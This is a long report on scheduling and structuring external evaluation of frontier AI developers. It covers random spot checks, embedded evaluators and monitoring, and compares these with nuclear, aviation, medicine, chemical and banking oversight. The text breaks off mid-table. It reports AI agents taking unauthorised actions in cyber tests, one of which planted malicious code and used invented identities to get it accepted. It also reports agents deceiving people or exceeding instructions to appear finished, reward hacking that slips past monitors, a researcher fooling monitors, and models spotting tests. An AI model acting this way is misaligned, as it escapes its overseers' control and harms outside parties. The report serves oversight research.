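With random spot checks, a company knows that evaluators may come within an agreed period but not on which day. Suppose its agent monitoring is off on one day in ten. Evaluators who visit on *n* random days have a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of finding it off at least once, which is 34% for four visits a year and 72% for twelve. If the company knew the dates, it could turn the monitoring on for every visit.

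A few spot checks a year are therefore likely to find habits but miss brief lapses. Evaluators can cover many more days by choosing past dates at random and asking for the complete records. The company can't change how it behaved on those dates, but it could alter the records unless they are stored where it can't edit them. This method also avoids some of the effect that Barnett and colleagues found, because staff didn't know at the time which days evaluators would examine.

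If evaluators keep their questions private, neither the company nor the model can practise on them. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 school mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspects that some of the answers had got into the model's training data. The company may still see private questions when evaluators send them to its servers, so the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests. Such guarantees can conflict with deeper access. METR got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's visible reasoning, but without the zero-retention arrangement that would have kept its tasks off OpenAI's records.

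A new question can still look like a test. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise METR's tasks because their style had become familiar. Tests built from real use should be more convincing. Evaluators could take a real coding session, change one detail to give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and let it continue. Before relying on the result, they could check whether the model can tell altered sessions from untouched ones, as the UK institute did with its simulations. Given one of each, a model that picks out the altered session about half the time is only guessing.

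Evaluators can also examine real use. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic studied reports from its own staff and conversations from outside customers who had agreed to take part in a pilot. This mostly avoids the problem of artificial settings because the model is doing real work. But many customers won't want strangers reading their conversations, and artificial tests are still necessary because a model may never encounter the rare situation in which it would do something terrible.

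Longer access lets evaluators build these better tests, as Apollo wanted to do. If evaluators can have only one improvement, the choice should depend on what they are trying to find out. For a question about the company, such as whether staff follow up on alerts, a random sample of past records takes little effort and is hard to prepare for. For a question about the model's intentions, a surprise visit adds little, and evaluators need more realistic tests and time to develop them.

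### Developers' objections

Companies have to pay for much of this outside testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, says that repeating a company's tests thoroughly takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations are qualified to do it. The Forum's members want to bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is sensible if it means waiting for a version worth testing, but the company chooses the date, and may choose one that leaves testers only three working days.

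A full 20 business days is also a long time when models follow each other quickly. Four weeks is about a quarter of the average gap between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. But much of the testing need not wait for the final model. The UK institute has considered doing most of it on a "proxy", an earlier and sufficiently similar model, and using the final window to check what has changed. It admits that nobody has defined "sufficiently similar", so this works better for small updates than for the large changes that most need testing.

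Unannounced visits burden developers more than scheduled ones. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may have to vet evaluators, provide managed laptops, make staff available at short notice or even pause a large training run. Developers could do the vetting and prepare the laptops once a year, so that only the date of a visit would be a surprise. Pausing a training run is much harder to justify, and evaluators could avoid it by restricting most spot checks to records and monitoring.

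The other main objection is security. The 2024 essay *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* acknowledged that early access can lead to leaks of release dates, product features and embarrassing demonstrations. It gave less weight to the engineering work involved, because ordinary API access did not seem to need much support. Evaluators have taken precautions against leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with unreleased models known only to the researchers involved and discussed under codenames. The UK institute uses one codename for the company and another for each test.

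Codenames don't help if models act outside the limits of the test. Ticong reports that during the UK institute's cyber tests, models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic said that failures in both the security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment.

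This is the most serious objection, because realism and safety conflict here. A convincing test of hacking skills needs something that looks like the internet, and the real internet is the most convincing option. When testing dangerous skills, evaluators will often have to accept a closed copy that the model may recognise as a copy. They can use real records to test its everyday behaviour, because nothing the model does during those tests can affect anyone outside them.

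## Collecting information between tests

Even a long and realistic test covers only what evaluators thought to check. Between tests, staff and customers use the model in new ways, attackers try new methods on it, and engineers change the software around it. Companies learn about these developments in several ways, and some of what they learn should determine when they run the next test and what it includes.

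### What planned tests miss

Some failures are so rare that a test will probably miss them. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. Evaluators who run 3,000 conversations have about a 3% chance of seeing it. In a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

Attackers also invent new methods after evaluators have written a test, and working practices drift. A team that checked every change an agent made in January may be approving changes in batches by June, even though the model and the written policy haven't changed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A test can also miss problems because the model recognises it and behaves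 well, or because the company shows evaluators its best-run team.

The table compares the main sources of information between tests. The speeds are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them across companies.

| Channel | What it detects best | Usual speed | Who hears first | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring of use** | Known kinds of bad behaviour | Seconds to days | The company's security staff | Misses unwatched traffic and unfamiliar behaviour |
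| **Incident reports** | Failures that did harm or nearly did | Hours to months | The company or the victim, then a regulator | Omits incidents that nobody noticed |
| **Misuse investigations** | Patterns across many conversations or accounts | Weeks to months | The company's investigators | Finds the less careful attackers |
| **Bug bounties** | Ways round a particular safeguard | Days to weeks | The company | Follows the prize money |
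| **Outside researchers** | Behaviour nobody planned to look for | Weeks to months | Often the public and the company together | Mostly limited to released models |
| **Staff and whistleblowers** | Ignored warnings and broken rules | The same day to years | A manager, the board, a regulator or a journalist | Fear keeps people quiet |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Whether internal controls work as described | Days to months | The company | The company sets the scope |

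### Monitoring and incident reports

At a frontier developer, the monitor is often another AI model that reads what an agent does and flags anything suspicious for people to review. It works better if it can also read the agent's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which access to the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Running the best monitors on everything would be expensive, so companies use cheaper ones widely and save the best for riskier work. Much of the checking happens after the agent has acted, when the harm may already have occurred.

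Monitoring can still expose a fault that earlier checks missed. OpenAI had already validated its sandbox when the security alert of 27 June 2026 exposed such a fault.

Monitoring can cover nearly all of a company's traffic and still leave a serious gap. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Companies should therefore report both how much activity goes unmonitored and what kinds.

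Incident reports cover what went wrong in practice, whether or not a monitor noticed. Some are legally due within hours or days, but generally counted only from when the company knows or suspects that something happened. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into the production systems of three organisations. These incidents had at first gone undetected. A test score could not have revealed them, and the extra access might even have improved the score.

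METR relied heavily on incidents to judge whether the agents inside four companies would attempt harm, and gave little weight to benchmarks of how models are inclined to behave. The incidents came from published reports, private disclosures by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish or appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

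Incident counts are difficult to compare between companies because a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look more dangerous. Reviewers need to know how thoroughly each company searched before they treat a rise in reported incidents as a sign of greater risk.

### Investigators, bounty hunters and outside researchers

Misuse investigators start with a suspicious account and work out what its owner is doing. This can uncover a plan that no single conversation would reveal. In the state-sponsored hacking campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, the attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model it was helping with defensive security testing. A safeguard test made of openly malicious requests would not have covered that approach. But investigators see only their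 own company's service, and a capable attacker can move to a model with downloadable weights.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find faults. Anthropic ran a public challenge in February 2025 to test classifiers meant to block questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests with thousands of attacks, the classifiers had cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every level. The automated attacks were evidently a poor substitute for inventive people who had time and a reason to keep trying.

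Anthropic's policy now lists bounties as one way to continually assess the threat of jailbreaks. The company also aims to make its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined, which suggests that the participants were still better when it set the goal. Bounties reveal little about problems for which no prize is offered, and few companies could offer one for reporting an ignored alarm or a badly run committee.

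Outside researchers choose their own questions and can find unexpected problems. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Few people would have thought to look for this in a release test. But researchers generally have to wait for a model's release, striking results are easier to publish than reassuring ones, and companies don't have to act on the findings.

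### Staff reports and whistleblowers

OpenAI has reported that its monitors catch more problems than its employees escalate. That is plausible for bad behaviour by agents, because they work faster than people can read. But staff can notice a manager overruling an alarm, or a deadline that leaves no time for a promised test.

They also sometimes notice an agent's behaviour early. In May 2026, for example, the OpenAI team saw the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access. No planned test appears to have revealed either.

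Leaked documents can expose decisions that no model test would reveal. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. Testing might have revealed this behavior, but not that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it.

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Any report about that officer goes to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, to protect the person who reported from retaliation, and to tell the board quickly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk. It also promises that no non-disparagement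 clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These rules are sensible, but the company investigates itself, and under the policy it "may" tell the public about a serious breach but doesn't have to.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. The protection covers people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices a problem would have to rely on more general employment law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients, although evaluators increasingly depend on what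 staff tell them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

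The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. A company must be able to discipline employees who mishandle secrets, but people who work with evaluators handle secrets constantly. Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could make them less afraid to share information by giving them a written list of what they may share and naming someone to decide unclear cases quickly and take responsibility for those decisions.

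### METR's three weeks inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can combine several of these channels because they can read logs, question staff and attack the monitoring themselves. In the March 2026 pilot, METR's researcher played a misbehaving agent. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Some weaknesses were gaps in the monitors' coverage, and others were ways to mislead a working monitor.

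These findings are less worrying than they sound because the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. METR concluded that monitors able to read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Today's models mostly plan in reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR thought such attacks would be very hard for them. There will be less reason for reassurance if future models can plan without writing anything down.

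METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff. It published fuller findings in May. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious problems, but Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem if the company refuses to fix it. The account also doesn't mention any check of whether staff review alerts quickly enough to prevent harm.

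### How far the companies have kept their promises

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised employee-like access, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic was the first to provide this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment and office space at Anthropic.

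Anthropic has so far done better at giving evaluators access to information than at letting them publish it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR had agreed to write earlier under different terms, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication altogether, but it made no redactions. For the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw far more, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of the key evidence out of the published version.

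On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitors. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

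Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

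Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. It offers real protection, but readers still won't know what OpenAI declined to confirm.

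Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and thinks the pilot plausibly meets the weaker pledge OpenAI made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. He argues that it does not meet Altman's stronger pledge. He is right on the plain meaning of "employee-like", since few employees need permission to speak to a colleague. The pilot still goes well beyond a few days of testing before a release. Within the agreed training run, METR can set its own priorities and examine checkpoints, training records and the monitors' output.

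### Whether evaluators should stay permanently

Charnock and colleagues argue that continuous assessment should now be the norm because findings about internal systems go out of date quickly. Evaluators who stay on can investigate a change when it happens and check that a repair still works after the next change. They also don't have to negotiate a new contract and relearn the systems each time. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events, but only as a stopgap.

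The benefits of continuous assessment are still largely a prediction. Charnock and colleagues draw on two completed assessments, one lasting three weeks and the other six days, so nobody can yet compare a year of continuous assessment with four good quarterly reviews. They concede that periodic reviews may be enough where systems change slowly, though they expect such cases to be uncommon.

The supply of evaluators is probably the tightest limit. Twelve companies each hosting a team of six all year would need 72 people with rare skills, plus more to cover holidays and rotation. METR is already committed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Every evaluator who moves into a company's offices has less time for release tests elsewhere, including at companies that refuse to host anyone. Developers also have to provide engineers, security staff and lawyers for as long as the evaluators stay.

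A permanent presence also makes secrets harder to protect. Courts may order the disclosure of what evaluators know, and precautions against leaks can't do much to prevent that. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny takes on a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids.

Evaluators may also grow close to the people they assess. They eat lunch with them, come to share their assumptions and may hope to work for the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, imposing a waiting period before they can join a developer they have assessed or its competitors, and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. However, rotation loses some of the familiarity that makes a long stay useful. Regulators with resident inspectors face the same trade-off.

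Financial interests can make the relationship even less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but the public should not count it as independent assurance when its main audience is the developer.

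Companies could start by keeping permanent evaluators on agent monitoring and permissions, which change often and have already caused serious trouble. Yearly reviews would still suit the board's procedures. Even permanent evaluators need deadlines for stating their conclusions, and Charnock and colleagues want a detailed public report from them at least every quarter. Without such a report, a team could spend a year finding small problems and helping to fix them without ever telling anyone whether the company was safe.

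### Automated audits and who checks them

Software can cover far more activity than a team of six. Gomez and colleagues list continuous auditing as one option for a company's internal auditors. An automated audit checks whether a company's controls are working, including the monitor that looks for bad behaviour. Every night, it could compare each agent's permissions with the approved list, confirm that monitoring ran on every session, and replay a known attack to see whether an alert reached the right person.

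Anthropic has a more ambitious plan, which it describes in its policy as "eyes on everything". It wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. This would catch many problems in logs that humans don't have time to read, but the company would also rely heavily on one set of tools for its understanding of itself.

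Those tools make mistakes. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known cases of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The monitors reliably caught about 90%. When a model could read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite the hack, around 40% of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard. But both tests used hacks the company already knew about, so they provide little evidence of how well the monitors catch unfamiliar ones.

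The review process can also miss serious cases that the monitor flagged. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively tested the stages in which software summarises the alerts and people review them, and that it sometimes changes filters without measuring what they now miss. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of serious cases, the summary keeps the crucial detail in 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what remains. The process then catches about 65% of serious cases.

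Evaluators can measure how much bad behaviour a review process catches by planting harmless imitations of such behaviour without telling the reviewers. If the process catches 16 out of 20, the best estimate of its catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. Twenty planted cases are enough to reveal a broken process, but too few to show that a good one has become slightly worse.

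Another method estimates how many incidents go undetected by comparing two channels. Suppose monitoring finds 40 incidents in a quarter, staff independently report ten, and five appear on both lists. The monitors caught half of the incidents that staff reported. If they caught half of all incidents, there were about 80, and both channels missed about 35. The true number is probably higher, because incidents that are hard for software to spot may also be hard for people.

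Somebody outside the company should run some of these checks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This is useful because a fault in those tests could affect OpenAI's judgement of every model it trains. Evaluators who use AI to help should prefer a model from a different developer. A model closely related to the one being tested may share its blind spots, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it might even help to conceal misbehaviour.

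### How a report becomes a test

A report should lead to one of a few recorded decisions. If it matches a written trigger, evaluators should start a test at once. If staff report that agents' permissions are growing faster than expected, the company could hold the next quarterly review a month early. If an incident reveals a new kind of behaviour, evaluators should turn the incident into a test and run it on every later model.

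The Hugging Face break-in has already led to one item of this kind, the simulated attack that exposed Anthropic's "Hacker-Opus" when automated alignment tests had not. Evaluators used an incident at one company to improve their testing of another company's model.

Information collected between tests often never leads to a new test. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the messages that the internal team had seen in May. A filter may also discard an alert before a person reads it, or a team may repair a fault and close the file without testing the repair. If a confidentiality agreement forbids anyone to mention an incident, an evaluator can't use it to write a test for other companies' models.

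Sometimes evaluators report a problem to the right person, who does nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators report first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, and then to a government agency if the company's arrangements fail. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

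A company could keep a register with an entry for every serious report, whichever channel it came from. Each entry would give the person responsible, the deadline for a decision, and either the test that followed or the reason for not running one. The next evaluators to visit could pick twenty closed entries at random and repeat the tests.

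## How nuclear power, aviation, medicines, chemical plants and banking time their checks

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicines, chemical plants and banks have spent decades working out when to check things that can do great harm, and they rewrote many of their rules after disasters. In all five industries, checks start before operation begins and continue afterwards. The industries differ mainly in who does the checking, how much depends on fixed dates, and how large a change must be to require a new check.

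### Nuclear power

Before a company can build and run a reactor in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve its safety assessments. The licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, Congress chose the 40-year term for economic and antitrust reasons, not technical ones.

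Most other countries put no time limit on the licence and instead require the operator to review the whole plant about every ten years, as Chopra, Diercks and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evaluation and Analysis of A Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports*. Plant staff compare the plant's design and operation with current safety standards in 14 areas. This comparison is useful because a plant can meet every condition of a licence from 1985 and still fall short of what engineers have learned since. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) adds that the ten-yearly review is done in addition to routine and special reviews.

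The United States relies on constant inspection instead. After an international team suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learn from the ten-yearly reviews, the NRC had Chopra and colleagues read 14 assessments by regulators in nine countries. Many of the problems the assessments described were familiar from American plants, but some were not commonly reported there. A scheduled review of the whole plant may find problems that constant inspection misses, though this doesn't show that American reactors are less safe.

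Nuclear operators often change their plants, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out which changes need permission. An operator needs permission to alter the plant or its procedures, or to run a test that its safety analysis doesn't describe, only if this would require new technical conditions in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four criteria cover anything more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure that the safety analysis already considers. Two cover accidents of a new type and failures with a new result. The other two cover a change to a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and a departure from the method used to show that the plant was safe.

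The operator needs the NRC's approval before making a change that meets any of the criteria. For other changes, the operator must write down why none of the criteria apply, keep the record, and send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months. An inspector can then question the operator's reasons for treating a change as minor.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows itself more time to review bigger changes to a reactor. It aims to review a power increase of less than 2% within six months, one of up to about 7% within nine months, and a larger one within a year.

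The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) sets out when an event should trigger an extra inspection. Staff first check the event against eight screening criteria, such as repeated failures of safety equipment or significant unexpected interactions between systems. If it meets any of them, staff estimate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. If the estimate is below one in a million, the NRC normally adds no inspection. As the estimate rises, the response can increase from a special inspection to a larger augmented team to a full incident investigation team. The probability ranges for these responses overlap, so managers can consider how uncertain the estimate is.

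Some events don't fit the calculation, so the NRC also considers a full investigation if the circumstances are "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". Even established triggers need upkeep. In May 2023 the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) recommended defining the screening process more clearly, with examples, and checking regularly whether it works.

Resident inspectors do the continuous checking in the American system. The NRC has about 150 of them, with at least two at each plant. On a typical day, they visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed known problems. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly. The programme began in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

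Charnock and colleagues cite the regulation behind these inspections as a precedent for embedded assessments of AI developers. The regulation gives inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and it forbids the operator's staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. To protect the inspectors' independence, the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from socializing with its employees.

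Inspectors' training may also not match the plant they inspect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes how the NRC assigned a new inspector to a plant with one type of reactor after they had done very well in training on another. Inspectors can also miss a slow fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, although the NRC had resident inspectors there.

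The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that decisions and proposals since 2025 cut routine inspection hours by 38% but keep the two resident inspectors at each plant. The NRC cites 25 years of improving performance and says that some inspections took a lot of work but found little. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of 95 reactors in the highest performance category, with only minor problems at the other five. This record supports some reduction, but inspections may have found little either because they were unnecessary or because operators behaved well when they expected them.

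### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate after analysis, ground tests and flight tests. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Most scheduled checks are of individual aircraft, because parts wear out. A small private plane needs an inspection every year. Airlines follow approved programmes that schedule checks by flying hours, flights and calendar time, from light checks every few hundred hours to a heavy overhaul every six to twelve years.

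If a dangerous fault in one aircraft is likely to exist in others of the same design, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a legal order that can require owners to inspect or repair the aircraft or change how they fly it. To help the FAA find such faults, the holder of a type certificate must report certain failures within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. Airlines must also continually analyse whether their maintenance programmes are working.

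The FAA has no fixed date for reviewing an aircraft's design. A type certificate stays valid until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it, so the safety of an old design depends heavily on how people treat changes to it. A minor change has no appreciable effect on matters such as weight, strength, reliability or handling, and any other change is major. If a change is so extensive that the design needs a substantially complete new investigation, the maker must apply for a new certificate.

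The first 737 dates from the 1960s, and in 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending the existing 737 certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS originally acted only at high speed and moved the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, based on a single sensor's reading.

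That was a material change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that FAA flight-test staff knew of the revision, but key certification engineers and the people deciding how much training pilots needed said they had been unaware of it. They had assessed a weaker version of the software than the one that went into service.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that covered how pilots should respond but didn't change the software. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. Airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft. The FAA took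 20 months to let it fly again.

Brundage and colleagues treat the disaster as a failure of self-certification. By their account, Boeing had come to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% of them felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems.

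This explanation fits well with the failure to treat the MCAS revision as material. Even a good definition of a material change, one important enough to take to the regulator, won't help much if the people applying it work for the manufacturer and know that calling a change material will delay the product.

### Medicines

A new medicine normally goes through three phases of human trials before approval. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 from several hundred to several thousand. Bad results in one phase can stop the programme before the next phase exposes more people.

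Even phase 3 trials are too small to find rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If ten million people then took the medicine, 10,000 of them might have that reaction.

Companies therefore keep reporting after approval, but less often as experience with the medicine grows. The standard EU schedule requires a safety report every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In the United States, companies report every quarter for three years and then every year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require quarterly reports again after approving a major change to a medicine, because experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

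The FDA also sorts manufacturing changes by their likely effect. A company needs approval before it sells a medicine made with a major change. It has to notify the FDA of a moderate change, often 30 days before selling the medicine, and can list minor changes in its annual report.

Companies must report urgent findings without waiting for any of these dates. They have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction, and seven days if a suspected reaction in a trial was unexpected and fatal or life-threatening. Regulators also search health records and reports from doctors and patients for patterns.

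Such reports work best for harms that are rare and distinctive. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that a doctor had little reason to blame the medicine for any one case. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial made the added risk clear. AI misuse may be similarly hard to spot, since a fraud committed with a model's help can look much like any other fraud.

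### Chemical plants

In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. About two months earlier, staff had removed a cracked reactor from a line of six and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. No properly qualified engineer had checked the design, and the only full-size drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

Modern rules are meant to catch changes like that one. In the United States, a company that handles large quantities of dangerous chemicals must have a written procedure for reviewing any change to its chemicals, technology, equipment or methods. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve with the same specification. Before making a change, staff must set out its technical basis, its effect on safety and how long it will last. Even a temporary pipe needs this review. New and significantly modified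 plants also need a safety review before start-up.

Each company that runs a chemical plant must study the hazards of the whole process and update the study at least every five years. It also audits its own compliance every three years. It must begin an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one. Between these checks, the company relies mostly on its own instruments, alarms and maintenance.

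American companies do most of this checking themselves. European rules involve the authorities more, and inspectors normally visit the most dangerous sites every year. A company can have the right procedure and not follow it. In 2005, BP began starting up a unit at its Texas City refinery without carrying out the required review, and an explosion during the start-up killed 15 workers.

### Banking

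A bank needs a charter before it opens. After that, US supervisors normally examine it at least every 12 months, or every 18 if it is small and healthy. Banks also file detailed accounts every quarter. The Federal Reserve gives the largest banks an annual stress test, which estimates how much they would lose in a severe recession and whether they would have enough capital left to keep lending. Some other large banks take the test every two years.

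A large bank must also submit a new capital plan within 30 days if its risks, finances or corporate structure change materially. In 2020, the pandemic made that year's stress test look out of date almost immediately, so the Federal Reserve ordered large banks to resubmit their plans and ran a second test before the end of the year.

Banking also has a legally binding if-then rule. If a bank's capital falls below set levels, regulators must impose increasingly severe restrictions, and at the lowest level they generally have to put the bank into receivership within 90 days. Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause had a similar if-then form, but the company had made it itself and could withdraw it.

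At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year. They can follow a problem as it develops, but they can also miss one because they are examining another part of the bank. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by one of its units, although dozens of examiners were working at the bank.

Several kinds of check failed at once at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The bank had grown so fast that its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. The 2022 test would have revealed little anyway, because its scenario had very low interest rates and the bank got into trouble when rates rose. The capital rule was not triggered in time, because the bank's official capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. Supervisors had found many weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them.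 On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

### How far the industries follow one pattern

The table compares the main American rules, with European ones where they add something different.

| Industry | Before operation | On the calendar | After a change or event | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | NRC licence | In most other countries, a full review about every ten years; in the US, a licence of up to 40 years with 20-year renewals and a summary of changes every 24 months | Approval for changes that meet any of eight criteria; extra inspections in proportion to the event | At least two resident inspectors at each US plant |
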